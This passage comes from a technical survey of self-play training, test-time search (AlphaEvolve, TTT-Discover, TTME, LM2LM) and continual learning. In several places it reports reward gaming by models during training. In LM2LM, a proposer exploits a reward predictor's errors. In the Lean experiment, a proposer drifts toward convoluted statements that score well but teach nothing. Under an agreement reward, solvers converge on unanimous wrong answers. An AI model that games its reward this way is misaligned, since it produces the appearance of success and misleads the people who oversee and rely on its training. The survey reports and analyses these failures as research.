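The starting model was CWM-sft, a coding model from Meta with 32 billion weights that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. After 150 steps of self-play training on 512 Nvidia H100 processors, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a baseline trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same repositories with the same settings, plus issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both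 benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did, so the skill transferred to a different kind of request.

Wei and colleagues estimate the noise in SWE-bench Verified scores at about 2 points. The improvement over the starting model is far larger, but small differences between training methods are less certain. A developer who had both self-made bugs and human-written issues would probably mix them, but the experiment did not test that combination.

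Difficulty again mattered less than the quality of the tasks. Rewarding the injector only for passing the checks, whatever the solver's success rate, worked almost as well as the full formula. The instructions for making bugs had more effect. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least from those. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs also did worse than one trained on bugs that changed as the model did.

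Self-play SWE-RL needs fewer human labels than ordinary training, but it depends heavily on human work. People wrote the repositories and most of their tests, and a correct repair often restores something close to what a programmer wrote. The method extracts many exercises from each project, much as Röpke and colleagues generate new problems from mathematical templates.

### Plateaus and narrowing tasks

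Both projects report improvement over at most a few hundred training steps, and longer or repeated self-play has often stalled. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applied the idea to agents that search for information and found that most of the gain came in the first rounds and little or none came after the second. In *MM-Zero* (2026), by contrast, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model that handles images improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau.

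Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer wrote a related but easier one for the solver to practise on. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer drifted towards long, convoluted statements. Late in the run, more than 80% of them ended in a choice between alternatives ("A or B or C"). These statements had the right difficulty but did not help the solver prove the original theorems.

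To fix this, the team added a third role, the Guide, which scores each new theorem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so a theorem with a difficulty reward of 0.75 and a Guide score of 0.2 earns only 0.15. With the Guide, self-play passed the ceiling the team had estimated for its best ordinary reinforcement learning run in fewer than 80 rounds. The estimated ceiling for self-play was 7% higher.

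After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the theorems than a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem, eight per round, while training on them. A theorem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is more useful evidence. The remedy also relied on human judgement, since the researchers read the proposer's output during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

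Tasks can become repetitive much earlier in training. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that self-made questions become less varied at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard diversity measures don't detect this. Keeping the questions varied raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls a similar problem "Diversity Illusion" and uses a memory of past questions to penalise repetition.

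*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more generally that progress stops when the generated tasks no longer contain anything new that the model can learn, and that better rewards alone cannot fix this. Bailey and colleagues' result fits this explanation, because their proposer could draw on unsolved theorems from outside the model.

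### Wrong answers in the training set

A self-made problem can also have a wrong answer or no definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by removing Absolute Zero's filter, which admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. The solver had to predict a program's output, and was rewarded either for being correct or for agreeing with its other answers. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earns 12/16 = 0.75, even if it is wrong. The researchers repeated the test in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

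| Solver's reward | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 14% | 53% | 53% |
| Correct output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. Every attempt then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer pushed the model toward a different answer. In Python, even a reward for the correct output failed, because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run. The artificial language rules out such programs, and accuracy in that language stayed close to its starting level.

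When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the invalid tasks through the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out problems did not collapse until the filter let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than designing rewards. Their evidence supports this for predicting program output, where a simple filter exists. In Bailey and colleagues' work on Lean theorems, self-play also had a strict checker but still needed a better reward to keep the tasks useful.

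Errors are harder to filter outside code. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge on pairs of answers and labels one answer in each pair as better based on how the model produced it. For one kind of pair, it labels an answer built from smaller subtasks as better than a direct one. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it agreed with this label only 21.1% of the time in the first round. The label became reliable only once the model that produced the answers could solve the subtasks.

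Röpke and colleagues measured the same issue in DéjàQ, their evolving set of mathematics problems. With all three kinds of rewriting, an outside model judged 44% of the problems invalid before training and 37% after. DéjàQ favors problems of medium difficulty, which should screen out invalid ones because attempts at them rarely succeed. This worked for the untrained model, but for the trained model, the problems with the best scores were more likely to be invalid, probably because valid problems of the right difficulty had become scarce. The training improved the model's ability to solve problems but never rewarded it for writing good ones.

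DéjàQ improved the solver despite these errors. Accuracy on a set of school problems with one extra clause rose from 77.4% to 83.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the original templates lowered it to 63.4%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, which was well within the margin of error. Evolving the problems thus prevented the harm caused by repetitive training on easy ones, but there is little evidence that it made the model much better at harder mathematics.

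Several remedies bring in help from outside the self-play loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human examples and selects tasks of medium difficulty. *SWE-growth* (2026) has a fixed teacher model attempt the same planted bugs as the student. Wei and colleagues advise against running self-play to its end, and recommend keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and to varied real data.

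### How much the pretrained model contributes

Much of Absolute Zero's gain probably came from abilities the pretrained model already had. Self-play brought the plain Qwen model to 46.8%, about the same as the 46.7% it reached with Alibaba's ordinary instruction training. The method helped the weaker Llama-3.1-8B less, raising it from 16.0% to 19.2%, while RLVR on curated problems reached 20.5%. Among the Qwen coding models, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 points with 14 billion.

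Pu and colleagues' filtered runs support the same conclusion. The score of a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself rose from 14% to 67% in Python without using the correct outputs, and supplying those outputs added only four points. Rewarding agreement can make a model more consistent but gives it no information about which answer is right, so the model must have been able to work out many of the answers at least some of the time before training.

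Self-play may still do more than polish existing skills. A proposer that supplies intermediate problems should make it easier for reinforcement learning to combine known steps into new procedures. In the Lean experiment, the model trained with self-play proved theorems that the best ordinary run was not expected to reach. But that model had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean proofs, so it started with considerable knowledge.

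### David Silver's bet against human data

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, thinks that reliance on human knowledge limits language models. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton published a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience", predicting that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience and that this experience will eventually far exceed the stock of human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes a plan centred on world models, simulations that let an agent predict the results of its actions. The agents would also keep adapting for months or years, an aim that Sutton shares at Oak Lab.

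Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reported that Sequoia Capital was leading a round of about $1 billion, with the terms still open. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker* later reported that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund. In June 2026, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, it gave six new recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

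It is unclear whether Ineffable Intelligence has published any results. Its funding shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but the main evidence for his approach is still its success in games, where AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and an exact score. A company that wants an agent to learn chemistry or engineering from experience has to build or learn a simulator first, and any errors in the simulator will affect what the agent learns.

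Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to advance much further. The self-play experiments give them a good argument, because pretraining supplies the knowledge that makes self-play possible. Two Go players who choose legal moves at random will still finish a game and one will win, so learning can start without prior knowledge. But a network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token program once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward.

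Human data could be necessary at the start and still become a limit later, so this argument does not refute Silver. But his approach is harder, because an agent that gives up human text needs another way to reach its first successes. Bailey and colleagues mention one attempt, a 2024 system that builds formal mathematics from axioms alone. Absolute Zero, Self-play SWE-RL and the Lean experiment instead start from a model already trained on a large amount of human writing.

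## AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover: searching on one problem at inference time

Search at inference time starts from one problem that somebody wants solved, such as speeding up a program that runs on thousands of machines, and uses far more computing on it than an ordinary question would get. Self-play instead has a model invent many tasks so that it gets better at all of them. Ord's concern that inference scaling adds to the cost of every question matters less for search, because a company can find a faster program once and use it for years. Most search systems don't change the model's weights, but TTT-Discover, from January 2026, updates them during the search by applying reinforcement learning to the single problem.

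### Why sampling needs a checker

The simplest search is repeated sampling, which makes many independent attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, called pass@N, is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
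| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, 50 attempts will include a correct answer 92% of the time, but on average only 2.5 of them will be correct. Picking one at random still gives a correct answer only 5% of the time. A majority vote can fail even if only 20% of the attempts share a mistake, because that mistake gets about ten votes and the correct answer gets two or three. Even a checker that accepts every correct answer and only 5% of the wrong ones would let through about 2.5 correct answers and 2.4 wrong ones, and drawing more attempts would not improve that ratio.

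The formula also assumes the same chance of success on every problem. A model that always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but 50 attempts at each problem would not raise its score.

In parallel reasoning, the model follows several lines of thought separately, then compares them and writes one answer. This needs no outside checker, but the model may make the same mistakes when comparing the attempts as it made in producing them.

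Guided search uses a checker during the search as well as at the end, keeping the better attempts and asking the model to improve them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TTT-Discover, tested this on a GPU kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The fastest kernel from 25,600 independent attempts took 5,352 microseconds. When the same model could build on its earlier kernels, the fastest from the same number of attempts took 2,061 microseconds, with no training.

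### AlphaEvolve: a frozen model and an evaluator

The best-known guided search system is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which combines the company's Gemini models with automated evaluators. It works as follows.

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which gives any new program a score.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from its store and puts them in a prompt.
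3. Gemini proposes a changed program.
4. The evaluator runs the program and scores it.
5. The system adds the result to its store. High-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts, but the system also keeps some variety.

Gemini's weights never change, so everything the system learns about the problem is in its store of programs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the rules for choosing and combining programs are designed by hand and partly specific to each field.

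One of AlphaEvolve's test problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solver splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size and subtracts each member of the second group from each member of the first, trying to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different results. As n grows, the lowest achievable count approaches a fixed fraction of n. Mathematicians knew that this fraction was between 0.379005 and 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924.

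The improvement is tiny, but anyone can verify it by calculating the overlap for AlphaEvolve's construction. The same is true of its results on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party will include either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to one another. Describing one party of 60 with neither group proves that R(3,13) is at least 61. Znews' *Google gây sốc* reported in March 2026 that AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers, including R(3,13), by one each, and that the old bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years.

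AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than the previous best method, which was based on work from 1969. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AlphaEvolve's First Year in Production* reports that a separate paper has verified the new algorithm, but that other figures from Google DeepMind's report on the first year still lack outside confirmation.

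Garattoni reports in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos* that Google claims AlphaEvolve's changes to its data-centre software saved 0.7% of its computing capacity and that other changes made Gemini's training 1% faster. Google can measure these savings well, but outsiders can't check its figures.

Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes uses in many more fields. Hong, in the news site DigitalToday, reports that AlphaEvolve reduced errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%. Google also mentions more stable power grids, but only in simulations. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) says that Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026.

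Automated search can also check candidates with formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof, instead of a numerical score. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents at Google DeepMind that use this method to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. Formal verification could extend automated search to problems where running and timing a candidate is impossible or proves too little.

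### TTT-Discover: reinforcement learning on a single problem

TTT-Discover adds test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it works on a given problem. (TTT-E2E uses the same idea to absorb a long text.) Ordinary RLVR aims for a model that does well on average over many problems. A search for a discovery needs only one excellent answer, and nobody minds if the other attempts are poor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

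J = ln E[ e^(βR) ]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. The resulting advantage for each attempt is e^(βR) divided by its average over the group, minus 1. A KL penalty also keeps the model near its starting point. For a group of four attempts, leaving out the penalty, the advantages are as follows.

| Reward | GRPO without division by standard deviation | β = 2 | β = 10 |
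|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.30 | +0.61 | +1.90 |
| 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.41 | −0.98 |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | −0.52 | −0.99 |

With β = 10, the model learns almost entirely from the best attempt. A high β makes training unstable early, but a low one stops working later, when all the good attempts have nearly the same reward. The program therefore adjusts β for each group by limiting how far the new weighting may move the model's distribution of attempts.

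The method also decides which earlier solutions to build on. It gives each solution s the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q(s) is the best reward reached so far by starting from s, and P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the store. T counts all the starts so far, and n counts those from s or its descendants. The constant c controls exploration. Suppose T is 99 and c is 1. A solution with Q = 0.90, P = 0.02 and n = 19 scores 0.90 + 0.02 × 10/20 = 0.91. An unused one with Q = 0.80 and P = 0.015 scores 0.80 + 0.015 × 10/1 = 0.95, so the program tries it next. If that start yields nothing better than 0.80, its score falls to about 0.88 and the search returns to the stronger solution. AlphaZero chose moves with a similar rule, but its Q was the average result from a position rather than the best.

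The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. A run had 50 training steps. In each step, the program picked eight earlier solutions and the model made 64 attempts to improve each one, which comes to 25,600 attempts per run. To save memory, the program trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 per problem, assuming 16,000 generated tokens per attempt.

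In the table below, the last two columns come from the same model with the same number of attempts.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Repeated sampling | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
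| TriMul kernel, H100 processor (microseconds, lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production contest (higher) | 847.67 million | 848.37 million | 772.43 million | 848.41 million |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The autocorrelation inequalities concern how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. TriMul is an operation used in protein-structure prediction, and AtCoder runs programming contests.

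The kernel is the clearest success in the table. It took 15% less time than the best human entry on the H100 processor it was tuned for, and 51% less on the older A100. In the fishing-net contest, the search started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and beat the winner by only 65 points. On a second kernel task, not in the table, the best human entry was slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached 0.70 on the cell data with the same model, so the weight updates may have added little there. A biologist who reviewed the cell-data result warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

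Part of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve probably came from the model rather than the search method. On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling from gpt-oss-120b alone beat AlphaEvolve's result, which came from Gemini 2.0 models.

Further tests on the TriMul kernel show which parts of TTT-Discover matter. The human record on this scale is 1,371 microseconds.

| Training on the problem | Start from earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
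|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Ordinary average reward | No | 5,329 |
| New objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Ordinary average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| New objective, β fixed at 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| New objective, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, and training without reuse barely helped. With reuse, ordinary reinforcement learning improved the time by 4%, while the new objective with an adjusted β improved it by 42%. Each row is a single run on one task, so the exact figures could change.

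ThetaEvolve, a 2025 system, had already combined test-time reinforcement learning with an evolving store of programs, using an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover, with an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size, did slightly better on both autocorrelation problems. It scored 1.50525 against ThetaEvolve's 1.50681 on the first, where lower is better, and 0.9472 against 0.9468 on the second, where higher is better. ThetaEvolve reached 1.50314 on the first problem, but only by starting from AlphaEvolve's construction, which scored 1.50317.

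TTT-Discover needs a reward that rises gradually as a solution improves. If a problem is graded only pass or fail and every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same reward, and the new objective can't favour any of them. SDPO, when run on single unsolved programming problems, avoided this by learning from error messages.

### Written memory against weight updates

If most of the gain comes from reusing good solutions, a search might not need weight updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), using a method they call TTME. The model's weights stay frozen, but it writes notes about its attempts and reads them before later ones.

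It keeps two kinds of notes. Guidelines give practical advice on avoiding errors or improving results, such as that a function for generating random numbers does not accept a certain setting. Strategies describe the idea behind a change that raised the score, such as averaging over several equally bad positions instead of correcting just one. The model updates both after every two search steps. For each program it tries to improve, it picks a strategy and turns it into a specific instruction. The model follows this instruction in half of the new attempts and is free to try something else in the other half.

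Liu and colleagues ran TTME inside the TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve frameworks. In the table, "search only" means a frozen model without notes.

| Framework and model | Task | Search only | Weight updates | TTME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős overlap (lower) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50524 | 1.50525 | 1.50433 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | 0.9492 |
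| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős overlap (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8-billion-weight model | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9474 | 0.9469 | 0.9481 |
| | Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |
| | Largest determinant (higher) | 0.5711 | 0.5764 | 0.5799 |

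TTME had the best score in all nine settings. In two of them, even the search without notes matched or slightly beat weight updates. With Qwen3-8B in the TTT-Discover framework, TTME also used 82.8% to 84.6% fewer floating-point operations, counting those for writing and reading the notes. Most of this saving is expected, since TTME leaves out training.

The nine settings cover only five tasks, and Liu and colleagues measured compute use on three of them. All five involve finding a mathematical construction that a program can score exactly, and four concern overlaps between functions. None involves kernels, contest programs or biological data, where TTT-Discover had some of its largest gains over sampling.

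The comparison also relies on scores copied from the original TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve papers. A better bound is valid even if luck helped find it, but comparing the methods would require several runs of each, and Liu and colleagues used one random seed in the ThetaEvolve framework. The time limits may differ too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a limit of 10 minutes (600 seconds) for each mathematical program, but TTME's programs could run for 1,000 seconds. Liu and colleagues list 1,000 seconds as the original setting.

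TTME's running time was 48% to 58% shorter, excluding the time spent evaluating programs. If all 25,600 programs in a run used their full 1,000 seconds, evaluation would take about 7,100 hours of machine time, spread over many machines. The percentage saving in total machine time could therefore be much smaller than the saving in model computation.

Combining notes with weight updates worked worse than notes alone. On the second autocorrelation problem, the combination scored 0.9441, slightly below the search that used neither. Training on a single problem may have made the model worse at writing or using notes, but each setting was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

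### Training a small model to guide a large one

Test-time training takes a lot of compute when the model is large. It also discourages good ideas that fail because of a programming error, along with the error itself. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separate proposing ideas from writing code. In their method, Guidance-TTT, a model with 8 or 14 billion weights proposes a change in plain language, and a much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the program. Only the small model learns from the score.

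A run takes 30 training steps with 128 attempts each, or 3,840 attempts. On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces tightly, the method scored 91.89 out of 100, while the best human solution scored 89.10. Its kernel for TriMul took 1,129 microseconds, almost the same as the leading public entry at 1,128. However, Jiang and colleagues left out two entries that ranked above their other references because those two used a different kind of code. In the same test environment, TTT-Discover's published kernel took 1,262 microseconds instead of the original 1,161, which shows how much such records depend on software versions.

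Training the guide raised the packing score from 84.85 to 91.89, but cut the kernel's time by only 2.5%, from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds with the smaller guide. The choice of frozen model mattered at least as much. The packing score was 83.19 when gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs, and 41.63 when the 8-billion-weight model was trained to write complete programs by itself. Showing the guide a second earlier solution lowered the packing score by almost 10 points but improved the kernel, so single runs of this method may vary a lot.

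Jiang and colleagues also compared costs on the packing puzzle. Guiding a frozen gpt-oss-120b with Guidance-TTT cost about $120 and scored 83.19, while training the same model directly with TTT-Discover cost about $283 and scored 83.72. Guidance-TTT was cheaper only because it made fewer attempts. It cost about 3 cents per attempt, compared with about 1 cent for TTT-Discover, which made 25,600 attempts. The saving is real if Guidance-TTT needs fewer attempts to reach a similar score, but TTT-Discover might have done nearly as well with a shorter run.

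### From found solutions to lasting ability

A search usually produces a solution that people can keep using, such as a faster kernel, but not a better model. AlphaEvolve never changes its model's weights, and TTT-Discover trains its model only to solve one problem. The search for a new problem starts again from the original model.

Developers could train the model on what the search finds. AlphaZero did this throughout its training. Searching ahead from a position gave better moves than the network's first guess, and the network learned to predict those moves, which made the next search stronger. A language model could similarly train on changes that improved a program, or use a solution found by search as the extra information for self-distillation.

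Learning from search is harder on open problems than in board games. AlphaZero got a new training example from every position in millions of games, while a week of search on one kernel may produce a single record-setting solution. That solution may also come from dozens of small edits, with no line of reasoning that leads to it from the problem. A model trained on it could memorise the solution without learning how to find others.

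There is little direct evidence on whether practice on one problem helps a model with others. Hübotter and colleagues' model improved when they fine-tuned it on successful answers, but they tested it on the problems it had practised on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on one problem from a mathematics collection improved a model on other problems in that collection. This suggests that practice can carry over, at least to similar problems. A more direct test would be to take a model that TTT-Discover had trained on one kernel and try it on a related kernel.

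Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They collected 300 records of experiments with training recipes, each containing a proposed change and its measured effect. A Qwen model proposed better new experiments when it had these records in its prompt. Fine-tuning the model on the same records made its proposals worse for ordinary language models and only slightly better for diffusion models, which have a different design. Fine-tuning it only on the changes that had worked did not fix this.

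### LM2LM: learning to search over training recipes

Lin and colleagues got better results by training the model to search across many tasks. Their method, LM2LM, trains a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to a small language model's architecture, objective or optimiser. Another model turns each proposal into code. The reward would ideally be the measured reduction in the small model's prediction error.

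Measuring it for every reward would be too expensive. Training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours, and a typical reinforcement learning run needs 25,600 rewards. The rewards alone would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

LM2LM therefore uses predicted rewards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each new proposal would help. Three times during training, Lin and colleagues ran some of the proposals with the highest predictions and added the results to the records, bringing the total to 200.

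They then tested the trained model on tasks held back from training, actually running every proposal. The table shows the average improvement over the standard recipe. A negative figure means the proposals made the small model worse.

| Model that makes the proposals | Ordinary language models (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Diffusion models (hundredths of a nat per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.9 | −4.2 |
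| Qwen, fine-tuned on 300 records | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Qwen, 300 records in the prompt | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 300 records in the prompt | +6.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen, trained with LM2LM | +17.1 | +7.1 |

LM2LM has the highest average for both kinds of model. But on ordinary language models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of the test cases, so its lead there comes from larger gains in some cases. Its proposals for these models made the result worse 39% of the time. Generating the training data and running the reinforcement learning cost about $56,000, slightly less than the $60,000 for collecting 300 real records.

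Updating the records with new experiments was important because the proposer learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. In one case, the predictor wrongly expected a change to the optimiser to help. This change's share of the training proposals for one model family rose from 30% to 79% without new experiments, but fell to 8% with them. By the end of an extended run, a predictor without updates ranked only 37% of proposal pairs correctly, worse than guessing, while the updated one ranked 61% correctly.

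This is better evidence of a lasting ability than a record on a single problem, because the trained model made good proposals for tasks it had not practised on. In another test, Lin and colleagues removed all Qwen3 models from training and from the records. The trained proposer still improved small Qwen3 models by 53.7 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with records. But the experiments scored individual pretraining proposals, not whole research projects, and did not cover post-training. A recipe that helps a small model may fail on a large one, where each test would take far more than 45 GPU-hours.

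## Cursor's live updates and TTT-E2E: learning after release

TTT-Discover discards its weight updates after each problem, and most released language models do not change between versions. Continual learning would update a model over time without losing what it learned earlier. Two recent systems each do part of this. Cursor retrains one shared coding model on its users' reactions, and TTT-E2E adapts a model's weights to the text it is reading.

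### Why released models keep fixed weights

A chatbot can seem to learn about its user. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. The weights stay the same, so correcting the model in one chat does not make the mistake less likely in anyone else's.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. The same weights contribute to many skills, so a change that lowers the error on legal contracts may raise it on chemistry. Retraining on all the old and new material together would avoid this, but it takes far too much compute to do often.

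*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the less resource-intensive remedies for forgetting into three groups. In rehearsal, developers mix some old training data with the new, which requires storage and may be impossible if the old data was private. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Architecture-based methods leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones for each task, which protects old skills but makes it harder for learning one task to improve performance on another.

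One popular way to add weights is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B and A together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, but according to Transformer, LoRA suits small changes better than large new skills.

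Developers also have reasons to want a fixed model. If every user's feedback changed the weights, hostile users could train the model to be abusive. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says customers trust a model because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic promises that each named version of Claude will stay the same, while OpenAI can change the model behind one of its tier names.

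### Whether a long context is enough

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. He says 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to running models for users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a model meets the real conditions inside an organisation, and reveals the mistakes it makes there, only when people use it. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but is never allowed an internship.

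Patel also presents the counterargument that a model could learn a job without changing its weights if its context window held six months of work, which is how long new employees often need to become useful. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it".

Current context windows are too short to hold that much work word for word. The longest ones Transformer mentions hold 1 to 2 million tokens, and a single attempt by Cursor's coding agent can use hundreds of thousands. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, the largest window would hold ten. A model can keep summaries instead, and in the TTME experiments, written notes worked better than weight updates for search on a single problem. But a summary contains only what seemed worth recording at the time. Patel adds that stored context keeps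 growing, while learning in the weights compresses experience, which he thinks helps a model apply it to new cases.

The reply is more convincing for facts than for skills. A customer's preferences or a project's naming rules fit easily into notes, but what a programmer learns from thousands of small corrections is harder to write down.

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas also predicted that year that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

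By early October 2026, there was little public evidence that this had happened. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after the July attack on Hugging Face, describes agents that still depend on text files inserted into their context. Chen and colleagues list integrating new knowledge smoothly as an unsolved problem. Laboratories may have made unpublished progress, and the deadline for Douglas's prediction is still almost three months away. Amodei's statement was too vague to check against a date.

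### Cursor's five-hour training loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer coding model on its users' reactions.

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. A data pipeline collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
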